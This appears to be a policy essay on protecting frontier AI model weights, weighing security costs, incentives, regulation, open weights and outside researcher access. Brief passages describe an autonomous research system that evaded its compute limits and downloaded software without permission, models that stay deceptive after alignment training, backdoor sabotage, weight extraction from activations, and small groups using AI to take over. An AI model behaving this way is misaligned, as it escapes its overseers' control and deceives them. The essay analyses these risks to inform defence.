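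By October Anthropic had become somewhat more hopeful. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments, tried real kinds of work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put little effort into the physical security to match, and it did not say how large the loss of productivity was. That figure would be more useful than either dollar estimate, because it would show whether a company could work under SL5 for a year or only for a few weeks.

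Staff would also have to accept much closer supervision. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, at higher levels of capability, companies adopt controls that even their chief executives could not bypass. Some researchers will dislike this enough to leave, and a rival with weaker security would want to hire them.

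### How security uses up the lead it protects

If alignment is hard, the main purpose of weight security is to protect the leader's lead, but strict security also slows the leader's research, which reduces that lead. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the leader is nine months ahead and a theft would cut its lead to three months. It can work under strict security for a year while its rival continues at full speed. Suppose also that this leaves a 10% chance of theft.

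| How much security slows the leader | Lead after a year without a theft | Chance of theft above which security pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4 months | 19% |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 28% |
| 20% | 6.6 months | 46% |
| 30% | 5.4 months | 64% |
| 50% | 3 months | Never |

The last column compares the average lead with and without strict security. If security slows research by 10%, for example, it is worth having when the chance of theft would otherwise be above 28%. If it slows research by 50%, the leader loses as much of its lead to security as it would have lost to theft. The leader loses much less if it prepares early and applies the strictest rules only when it needs them. A 20% slowdown shortens the lead by 2.4 months if it lasts a year, but by less than three weeks if it lasts three months.

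Security work done alongside other research also uses up little of the lead. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that Amodei said it might wait longer if safety and security had not progressed enough by January. Lifland estimates that such a delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Permanent restrictions on researchers would use up far more of the lead.

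The lost lead is not entirely wasted if safety research continues at full speed, since a careful leader wants more time before it builds a dangerous model. But the rules slow safety researchers too. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal processing, need to read the numbers inside the model and often change them, so they can do little with software that only accepts text and returns an answer. At SL3, the safety team would have to share the 50 places RAND allows for such direct work with the engineers who train the model.

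At SL5, enclaves run only approved programs. This rule suits routine tests better than new research, where researchers use each result to decide which program to write next. A researcher who runs four new programs a day would finish a series of 100 in 25 working days. If each program had to wait a day for approval, the series would take 100 working days.

These restrictions would interfere with methods companies already rely on. Anthropic includes evidence from interpretability in all its recent system cards. It has also tested its methods for assessing alignment on models it deliberately trained to be misaligned, and training such models requires access to weights.

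A company could give safety researchers priority access, or have them develop their methods on weaker models outside the enclave and bring in only the finished tools. That should work well if alignment is easy. If it is hard, the worst problems may appear only in the strongest model, so restricting access to that model would do the most harm in the case where safety research is most needed.

Security that slows safety research can still be worth having. Suppose the leader pauses for its whole nine-month lead to work on safety. If somebody steals the model at the start and needs two months to get it running, the leader gets only two months of work done before the thief catches up. With a 50% chance of such a theft, an unprotected leader averages 5.5 months of work. Security that prevented the theft would be better as long as it slowed the safety researchers by less than 39%. If the chance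 of theft were only 20%, the limit would be 16%.

A careful developer would need some of these measures even without the threat of theft. Anthropic's records of development should help it notice either a spy or a misaligned model, and a rule against running unapproved programs limits what either could do. So protecting weights is responsible for only part of the slowdown.

### Why companies spend too little

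Nevo gives two reasons why the market will not produce enough security. The first is that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm a successful attack could cause. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would be unaffected in peacetime.

If a state steals a model's weights and uses the copy in secret, the company's customers have no reason to leave, so others can bear most of the harm. Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $200 billion, and that $8 billion of security would cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. The security would prevent an average of $3 billion in losses to the company, which is less than it costs. Counting everyone, it would prevent an average of $63 billion in losses.

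Nevo's other reason is competition. If a company pays for high security and its rivals don't, it has less money for research and its researchers work more slowly. Ladish calls this a tragedy of the commons, and thinks some companies would underinvest in security even if a few invested properly.

A company's spending on security also protects the world less if its competitors don't pay for security too, because a thief can steal a similar model from one of them. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 30% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 66%. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 53%. If all three do so, it falls to 14%. The first company to pay therefore achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that all three could achieve together.

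This gives even a public-spirited company a reason to hold back. Anthropic used a broader version of the argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It wrote that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

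### How far commercial interest goes

AI companies will protect their weights to some extent without outside help or pressure, because weights are among the most valuable things they own. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, and expected to double soon. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, at the upper end of the range other assessments suggest.

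AI companies have the strongest commercial reason to defend against criminals, because a theft by a gang would probably become public, which could embarrass the company and drive away customers. A company therefore has good reasons of its own to reach SL3. Many customers, such as banks, will also want evidence that the company can keep their data safe, and some of the defences that protect data also protect weights.

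These reasons are much weaker when the thief is a state. A company may never learn that an intelligence agency has copied its model. Even if the agency passes the weights to a foreign competitor, the company already competes with distilled and open-weight models that are only months behind. It would lose some sales, but probably not enough to justify spending a third of its budget on security. Nearly three years ago, Ladish thought existing incentives might take companies to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but not to SL5. The first half of that forecast now looks about right.

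A company's incentive to pay for security may grow as models take over more AI research, because a thief would then get the skills of its best researchers along with a product. But each week of research also becomes more valuable, so the company loses more when security slows it down.

### What the leading developers promise

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which resemble RAND's SL3 except in how they treat insiders. RAND puts insiders among the main threats that SL3 should stop, but since May 2025 the security part of ASL-3 has not covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic's reason was that few employees could steal a model, and that for biological weapons the larger danger was a jailbreak that many people could use. This is reasonable if the worry is misuse by large numbers of people, but it is a poor reason if a careful developer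 could lose its lead because of one stolen copy.

The policy mentions SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly at that level once models reach its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, or once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In the second case, the stated aim is that stealing weights should not make even groups backed by the leading states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 may be too low for that, since it is not meant to stop those states' top-priority operations.

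Anthropic says it has now crossed the second threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic bases this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. So by Anthropic's own recommendation, the industry should already be at about SL4. Anthropic itself has promised only to keep its existing protections, carry out ambitious security research and monitor its development more closely.

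Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it set out the safety and security measures each level of capability would require and included a commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, says that the company could always revise these promises and had warned that it might drop some if other developers didn't make similar ones.

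Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment for the case where it has a significant lead. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Security would protect the most time for safety work in this situation. But the promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a company that thinks its rivals are a few weeks behind would never have to keep it.

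OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less in the 2025 versions that Nevo examined. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI named no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so a promise in one is weak evidence of what a company will do two years later.

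Other companies have promised even less, or nothing. Twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that followed a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only twelve had published a safety policy when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover risk management in general, and only what companies had written down, so a company may protect its weights better or worse than its score suggests.

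### What the law requires and who checks

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines are also small compared with the cost of high security. If moving to SL4 cost $1 billion a year, complying would save a company money only if it otherwise expected more than 1,000 maximum fines a year. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises SL2 and keeps that promise is safer from fines than one that promises SL4 and falls short.

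European law has stronger penalties. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice and giving the European Commission's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code's safety and security chapter calls for plans against insiders and non-state outside attackers, which corresponds roughly to SL3. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect whether it invests in SL4, though the code does not clearly require that level.

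In the United States, NIST's July 2026 draft is voluntary and does not set a security level. It covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, suppliers and staff to separate work. RAND's SL3 is a list of recommended measures in a research report, so a company that says it has reached SL3 is relying on its own assessment unless it brings in an outside assessor.

| Document | Security level | Who checks |
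|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | About SL3, except for sophisticated insiders | Outside reviewers, mainly on procedure |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | None named | Mostly the company |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties | Mostly the company |
| SB 53 | None of its own | California, against the company's own framework |
| EU code of practice | About SL3 | The European Commission |
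| NIST draft, July 2026 | None | Nobody |
| RAND's SL3 | SL3 | Nobody, unless the company hires someone |

Anthropic goes further than most companies in allowing outside checks, but these checks would not reliably show whether a state could steal its weights. About once a year it hires an outside firm to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. If a risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must also give outside experts an almost complete copy. These experts can criticise the company's reasoning about security, but they review a report rather than try to break in.

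Better checks on AI companies would require giving auditors much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of these companies lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of confidential information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

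For SL4 and SL5, the auditors would also need to attack the way a state would. Ladish points out that hired testers are less skilled than the best government hackers, and can't legally plant a spy or tamper with a supplier's products. Nevo therefore wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test the most important AI systems every quarter. The agencies would use secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords, and companies would have to quickly fix any serious problems they found.

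### Rules for everyone and public money

In a separate study, RAND describes four ways to get companies to meet security standards. The government could enforce standards on developers of high-risk models. It could approve developers for federal contracts if they met the standards. An industry group could certify its members. Or companies could continue to regulate themselves, with more intelligence and technical help from the government.

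Only enforced standards deal directly with both of the problems Nevo describes, because they make a company pay for security that mainly benefits others and make its rivals pay too. Federal contracts would help only if they were worth more than the security cost, and a company might build one secure system for the government and leave its other copies less protected. An industry group could certify companies at SL3, which they already have reasons to reach, but its members would have to agree before it could ask for much more. Self-regulation with government help would make security cheaper, but a company could still gain by spending less than its rivals.

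Congress has not settled on any of these. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a draft bill.

Nevo proposes that the government should also pay for much of the work. The White House would lead a national programme over two to three years. The defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does, and would work with the National Science Foundation on secure AI hardware. The government would also release some of the anti-tampering technology it has not shared. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead construction of the full-scale data centres. The government would own these centres and companies would help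 to run them, as contractors do at the national laboratories.

Public money makes most sense for work that every company can use. If developing a tamper-resistant chip cost $5 billion, three companies working separately would spend $15 billion in total on much the same thing. The government could pay once and let all three use the result. The government also has an interest in preventing harm that a company doesn't count when it decides how much to spend on security.

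Ladish also wants the government to be heavily involved, but not to do the work alone. The NSA and the FBI have been hacked too, and the government can't pay what the best security engineers earn at technology companies. It is also slow and understands AI systems less well than the companies that build them. Ladish suggests some kind of partnership, possibly with fewer AI projects, because each additional project gives thieves another target.

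However, public money can't easily make up for slower research, which may be the largest drawback of high security. A common rule could spread the delay fairly among American companies, since each would lose about the same amount of time, but they would all lose ground to foreign rivals who did not follow the rule. By the earlier figures, a year at 90% of normal speed would shorten American companies' lead over China by 1.2 months.

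An international agreement could reduce this cost. In its recommendations, Anthropic says that developers need to defend their weights only against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, so those inside it need not treat one another as threats. If China joined such a regime and other countries could verify its compliance, American companies might need much less than SL5. Without such an agreement, they have to plan for attempted theft by Chinese intelligence agencies.

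## Open weights, outside researchers and secrecy

Strict security also has drawbacks for people outside the company. Many of them want AI companies to be more open, but in different ways. Some want a company to publish its weights for anyone to download. Some want outside researchers to be able to study a model that stays on the company's machines. Others want the company to tell the public what it is building and how dangerous it might be. Securing a model's weights rules out only publishing those weights. A company could keep its best model at SL5 and still publish weaker ones, invite researchers in and report what the best model can do.

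### The case for publishing weights

More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Part of their case is that a start-up or university can adapt a published model to its own work without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models for minority languages, which a large company may have little reason to build.

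Publishing also gives users control. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, so patients' records stay in the building, and the developer can't change the model or withdraw it. If a thousand hospitals rely on one company's servers, a single attack could cut them all off. Separate copies avoid that risk, although they share any flaw in the model. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

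Open weights also help safety researchers. Hossain and colleagues could test whether safeguards survive tampering without any developer's permission, because all the models were open-weight. Other researchers can repeat the experiment years later on the same files, whereas a company can update or retire a closed model at any time. Much of what people outside the leading companies know about removing safeguards comes from such work.

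### Why the most capable models are different

A company that publishes its weights gives them to everyone, including terrorists and small criminal groups who could never have stolen them. Hosting sites can take the weights down, which deters casual users, but they can't delete copies that people have already saved. Bengio and colleagues also warn that attackers can use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, whose developers might notice if attackers tested those models directly.

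The loss of monitoring may matter most for hacking. Attackers who use a closed model reveal their methods and targets to the company that runs it. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of exposure held many attackers back, and that the Chinese company Z.ai removed this risk by publishing the weights of GLM-5.2, a model good enough for long hacking tasks.

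Dario Amodei replied to the letter in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where defence takes much longer than attack. This is a good reply to the signatories' claim about defenders, which they base on cybersecurity.

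A company can decide whether to publish a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. This test sensibly allows the company to publish a model that is no more dangerous than those already available. But small increases compound. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%, even though each release looked acceptable by itself.

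The arguments for and against publication therefore mostly apply to different models. Publishing does a lot of good and little harm when a model can't help much with weapons or serious hacking. If the model can help with these, the benefits are similar but the possible harm is far greater, and nobody can reverse the decision.

### What developers and governments want

Developers disagree less than their public quarrel suggests. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign the letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Google and OpenAI signed, but they still keep their most capable models closed, and signing didn't commit them to publishing any. Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and Amodei described the harmless ones as "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for dangerous abilities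 and alignment problems in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. To test them before release, it retrained versions of them to be as harmful as it could. It reported that even these versions did not reach its *high* threshold for dangerous capability. This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, because some users will remove the refusals.

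Governments have not settled on a policy. Amodei mentioned reports that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He thought a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own instead of leaving their development to China.

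In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals. It may have to soon, because the British government's AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

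### What researchers can do through an interface

Most outside research does not require a copy of the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, a researcher sends the model text and reads its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability of each possible next token. White-box access gives a researcher all the model's activations (the numbers it calculates while processing a text), its gradients (how a small change to each weight would change the result) and the ability to retrain it.

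| Research | What it needs | Whether an interface is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for jailbreaks | Text in and out | Yes |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | A version without refusals or filters | Yes, if the company provides one |
| Measuring how nearly the model gave another answer | Token probabilities | Yes |
| Testing whether retraining removes safeguards | Fine-tuning | Often, if the company's machines do the training |
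| Studying the model's internal processing | Activations, and often the power to change them | Partly |
| Trying new ways to analyse or edit the weights | The weights themselves | No, unless the researcher's program can run beside them |

The company can therefore let outsiders do some white-box research without giving them the weights. The outsiders send instructions, the company's machines run them next to the model, and only the results come back. This is harder for interpretability research because activations are so large. Suppose a model has 100 layers that each produce 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. The activations for a single token would total 3.2 megabytes and take about 27 minutes to leave an enclave with an output cap of 2 kilobytes a second. Researchers would have to do their analysis inside the enclave and take out only a summary.

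Deep access can also help a thief. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred details of a model's design from token probabilities alone. Activations could reveal much more. One step in a model's arithmetic might use 256 million weights to turn 16,000 numbers into another 16,000. Someone who recorded the exact inputs and outputs of that step for 16,000 suitable tokens could in principle work out all those weights by solving simultaneous equations.

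*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to rate such risks. It rates the risk of model theft as medium when an evaluator can only query the model, and high when the evaluator can read its internals. It rates the risk of sabotage, such as a hidden backdoor, as high when the evaluator can change the model. The ratings are only indicative, and Google, which has closed models to protect, supported the project. Still, the ratings give a company good reason to allow outsiders the access each experiment needs, instead of refusing them all or giving them full access.

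### Which kinds of access fit SL3 and SL5

Remote access is the easiest to arrange. The company gives a researcher a temporary account, limits it to what the project needs and logs every request. This is compatible with SL3, where customers can use the model in much the same way. At SL5, the protected models are on a network with no outside connection, so a researcher can't log in from a university. But Thiergart and colleagues allow the isolated network to include secure offices in other cities, and an outside researcher could perhaps work from one of those.

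Another option is a secure room on the company's premises, like those that companies in other industries use to show confidential documents to auditors. Under the SL5 draft, an outside researcher would need a constant escort, the company would log everything the researcher did, and only approved programs could run inside a weight enclave.

Those rules would leave evaluators very little time for experiments. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each new program had to wait a day for approval, a team that could normally try 20 in five working days could try only five. Outside evaluation can work under SL5 only if companies let evaluators start much earlier.

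Evaluators who work inside the company full time would lose less time, because the company would vet them only once and they could learn its systems before a new model arrived. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations resident inspectors at power plants, and limits how long each one stays so that they don't grow too close to the operator. At SL3, five such evaluators working directly with the weights would take up a tenth of the 50 places RAND allows.

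A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can delay the release while outsiders test the model. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. By late September, anyone could download the weights, and Anthropic was warning of a major risk of cyberattacks.

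Delaying a release even briefly can be useful. The American government's testers at CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model 22 days after its release, too late to affect the decision to publish it. A one-month delay would have let them finish first. But a delay helps only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the results are bad, or if defenders use the time to fix the flaws the model can find.

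| Kind of access | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access with logging | Fits | Only from a secure office on the isolated network |
| Secure room on site | Fits | Fits, with escorts and approved programs |
| Evaluators inside the company | Fits, within the limits on numbers | Fits, if they pass the deepest vetting |
| Delayed release | Fits until publication | Fits until publication |

### When security becomes an excuse

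Companies can use security to justify much more secrecy than protecting their weights requires. Publishing a model's score on a hacking test gives the public important information and almost no help to a thief trying to copy the model, while publishing a map of the company's network would mainly help thieves. Anthropic and OpenAI separated the two kinds of information in December, when they announced the cryptographic weaknesses but not the details.

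Protecting algorithmic insights creates more secrecy than protecting weights, because a company has to restrict what its staff write and say. The SL5 draft lists research and model outputs among the assets to protect, so a company that followed it could end up keeping the results of its own safety tests secret.

Outside auditors already have trouble getting information. Hurel and colleagues describe developers who restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves evaluators knowing too little to do their job. The worries are reasonable, since Meta lost control of its first Llama model after sharing it with researchers. But a company can address most of these worries with temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and the other controls that auditors accept elsewhere. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked better auditing of AI companies seventh among their priorities,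 one place above a tamper-proof device for weights, so they evidently thought both were worth pursuing.

A non-disclosure agreement can become a problem if it lets the company decide which findings an auditor may publish. One remedy is to let the company remove specific details but not conclusions, and to have someone independent read the full version. California's SB 53 partly follows this approach. A developer that removes information from its published safety documents for security reasons must describe the kind of information removed and the reasons, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the law treats a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could keep quiet about a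 government stealing its best model.

Employees who want to report wrongdoing may be the people most at risk from strict security. The SL5 draft calls for a programme against insider threats, with close monitoring and the power to suspend people's access. It builds on a government standard that describes how disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. Someone who has spent months warning that a project is reckless may show the same signs. Anonymous reporting is also difficult on a network where the company logs everything.

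A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a warning. Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers, some time after he had warned its board about weak security. He said the document contained nothing sensitive, and OpenAI said his warning had not led to his departure. Few outsiders could see the document, so most can't judge who was right.

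That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, but asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and protects staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But it protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who happened to find a problem might not qualify.

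Independent evaluators inside the company could help here too. An employee could show them secret evidence without taking it out of the building, if the company did not monitor those conversations. This would be especially useful at SL5, where almost any other way of reaching outsiders would break a security rule.

### How alignment difficulty changes the balance

If alignment is easy, the case for publishing low-risk models is stronger, because a model without dangerous abilities offers little to misuse. Developers could also make more models safe to publish by removing harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. Easy alignment doesn't make the most dangerous models safer to publish, since anyone who downloads one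 can retrain it to obey them.

If alignment is hard, developers need more people looking for faults in their models. Suppose each outside team has an independent 5% chance of finding a hidden fault. Ten teams would have a 40% chance of finding it, and 50 teams would have a 92% chance. But publishing the weights to attract those 50 teams would also let any group train the model further without care. If deeper access raised each team's chance to 15%, ten teams working under supervision would have an 80% chance of finding the fault, and the company would not have to publish the weights. So a company can make up for much of what it loses by not publishing, but only if it gives researchers deep access.

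Some people who think alignment is hard are not very worried about open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the danger comes from frontier companies whose AI systems could soon improve themselves, and wants to stop work on self-improvement without banning open models. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks current open models are not capable enough for self-improvement and that smaller developers lack the computing power for it.

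That is a fair argument for leaving today's open models alone. It would no longer hold if somebody released the weights of a model that could automate AI research, because any group with enough chips could keep developing AI while the frontier companies paused. Researchers can use today's open models to develop methods for studying such a system, but they would have to test those methods on the system itself, with its weights secured.

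## When weight security helps little or does harm

Weight security can prevent harm whether alignment is easy or hard and still not be worth buying. It costs money, and it changes how companies and governments behave, sometimes for the worse. A fair test of the argument has to count the harm that security causes as well as the harm it prevents.

### A test for the argument

The strong version of the claim is that, at every level of alignment difficulty,

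*harm prevented > side effects + cost*

The harm prevented is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the damage a theft would do. Side effects include delayed benefits, slower safety research and new dangers such as sabotage by a frightened rival. A weaker version of the claim requires the harm prevented to exceed the side effects only on average, weighted by how likely each level of alignment difficulty is. Anyone who relies on this version needs at least a rough view of how hard alignment is, so it doesn't completely avoid that dispute.

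The table below gives an example in billions of dollars. All the numbers are invented, and the levels come from Martin's ten-level scale. In the example, protection lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points.

| Alignment difficulty | Probability | Harm prevented | Side effects | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (level 1) | 20% | 45 | 30 | 20 | −5 |
| Fairly easy (levels 2–3) | 35% | 120 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
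| Hard (levels 4–7) | 35% | 300 | 100 | 20 | 180 |
| Nearly impossible (levels 8–10) | 10% | 30 | 40 | 20 | −30 |
| Weighted average | | 159 | 59 | 20 | 80 |

With these numbers, the strong version fails at both ends of the scale, but the weaker version holds by a wide margin. The average would turn negative only if the probability of "nearly impossible" rose above about 75%, or that of "very easy" above about 95%, with the other levels keeping their relative proportions. The verdict is much more sensitive to other inputs than to these probabilities.

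| Change | New average |
|---|---|
| The cost triples to 60 | 40 |
| Protection lowers the chance of theft by 10 points instead of 30 | −26 |
| The leader is careless, so the harm prevented in the hard case falls to 33 | −13 |
| The leader stops in the nearly impossible case, so the harm prevented there rises to 500 | 127 |

Whether securing the weights is worthwhile therefore depends more on whether the defences work, and whom they protect, than on their drawbacks. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right about leading states and protection lowers the chance of theft by only 10 percentage points, it fails the test in all four rows. In this example, the reduction must be at least 15 points for the benefits to match the drawbacks on average.

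### The two ends of the scale

According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, even superhuman systems at level 1 basically do the commonsense version of what people ask. The remaining dangers are that people misuse the system or are reckless about the goals they train into it. Suppose misuse is also containable, because software makers fix flaws before attackers exploit them and health agencies can stop a new disease quickly. Theft would then do limited damage, and strict security would mostly keep a useful product from people who would benefit.

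Most of the delay comes from SL5, the top security level. A model on an isolated SL5 network can't serve customers, so if it would be worth $5 billion a month to them, a six-month delay costs them $30 billion. A company at SL3 can sell access to its model, which avoids most of that loss. Even in this favourable world, ordinary protection against criminals and insiders is probably worth having.

But even if alignment is easy, a model that obeys its owner perfectly could help a thief make a weapon that nobody can defend against. If theft did $1 trillion of damage in the first row instead of $150 billion, protection would prevent $300 billion of harm and the net benefit would be $250 billion. Arguing against strict security when alignment is easy therefore requires good evidence about defences against disease and hacking, as well as about alignment.

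*How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes how success with weaker systems can be illusory progress at levels 8 to 10. In its example, a company spends years successfully removing deception from systems up to human level, trusts the same methods with a more advanced system, and deploys one that is still deceptive. A leader with well-guarded weights could use its whole lead making this kind of progress. If it would fail at alignment 98% of the time and a thief 99%, keeping the thief out hardly changes the outcome.

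The time is valuable if the leader uses it to stop. In the earlier example of a nine-month lead, preventing a theft on the day the leader stops gives the leader and its allies seven more months to persuade governments to stop everyone.

Without such an agreement, stopping achieves much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, so a year's progress would take less than 13 months and ten days. Even that assumes the company keeps its staff and chips out of use. The blog expects them to move to rivals, which could speed up progress, and the most safety-conscious company would lose its influence over policy. A company that stops alone might still change minds by showing how seriously it takes the danger, but protecting that opportunity is most of what its weight security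 would achieve.

### A careless leader

The argument that weight security helps when alignment is hard assumes that the leading developer is more careful than the people who might steal its weights. If it isn't, security protects a lead that nobody will use for safety.

However, a theft leaves a careless leader with its model and adds a second project. Suppose alignment is hard, a careful project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 90% chance. If the two risks are independent, a careless thief who steals from a careful leader raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 10% to 91%. If the leader is careless too, the theft raises it from 90% to 99%.

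Theft therefore adds 81 percentage points of risk when the leader is careful and 9 when it is careless. This is why the harm prevented fell to a ninth, from 300 to 33, in the example with a careless leader. With the same invented figures, protection is worthwhile on average if the chance that the leader is careful is at least one in seven.

The same holds if the thief is more careful than the leader, since the careless leader remains. A theft could lower the risk only if the thief did something to restrain the leader, such as using the copy to prove publicly that the model was dangerous. Governments that want such proof have easier ways to get it, including tests by outside evaluators.

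Carelessness is dangerous even when alignment is fairly easy. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a system that researchers built to do research by itself. It tried to get round limits on its computing time and download software without permission, because its goal was to complete research and its designers had not included resource limits in that goal. Ordinary training would have fixed this if somebody had applied it carefully. A much more capable system with an equally crude goal could do far more damage, even if its developers knew how to prevent it.

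Security can still do harm by helping a careless company stay ahead. Customers and investors may prefer a company whose models nobody can copy, and public money spent guarding its weights can't go to a more careful rival. But a company probably can't reach SL5 without government help with vetting staff, sharing intelligence and testing defences. The government can make that help conditional on safety, for example by requiring the company to accept evaluators who can halt a training run.

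### Power in the hands of a few

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and their refusal has defeated many coups. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would weaken that check. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper arguing for cooperation between states, cites work by Davidson and colleagues on how a small group might use AI to take over.

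Alignment doesn't protect against such a plot, because an aligned model does what the people in control intend. A plot might even be most likely to succeed when alignment is easy, since the plotters could rely on their systems. If nobody else had a model that good, weight security would help keep it that way, leaving others without a similar model to detect or resist the plot.

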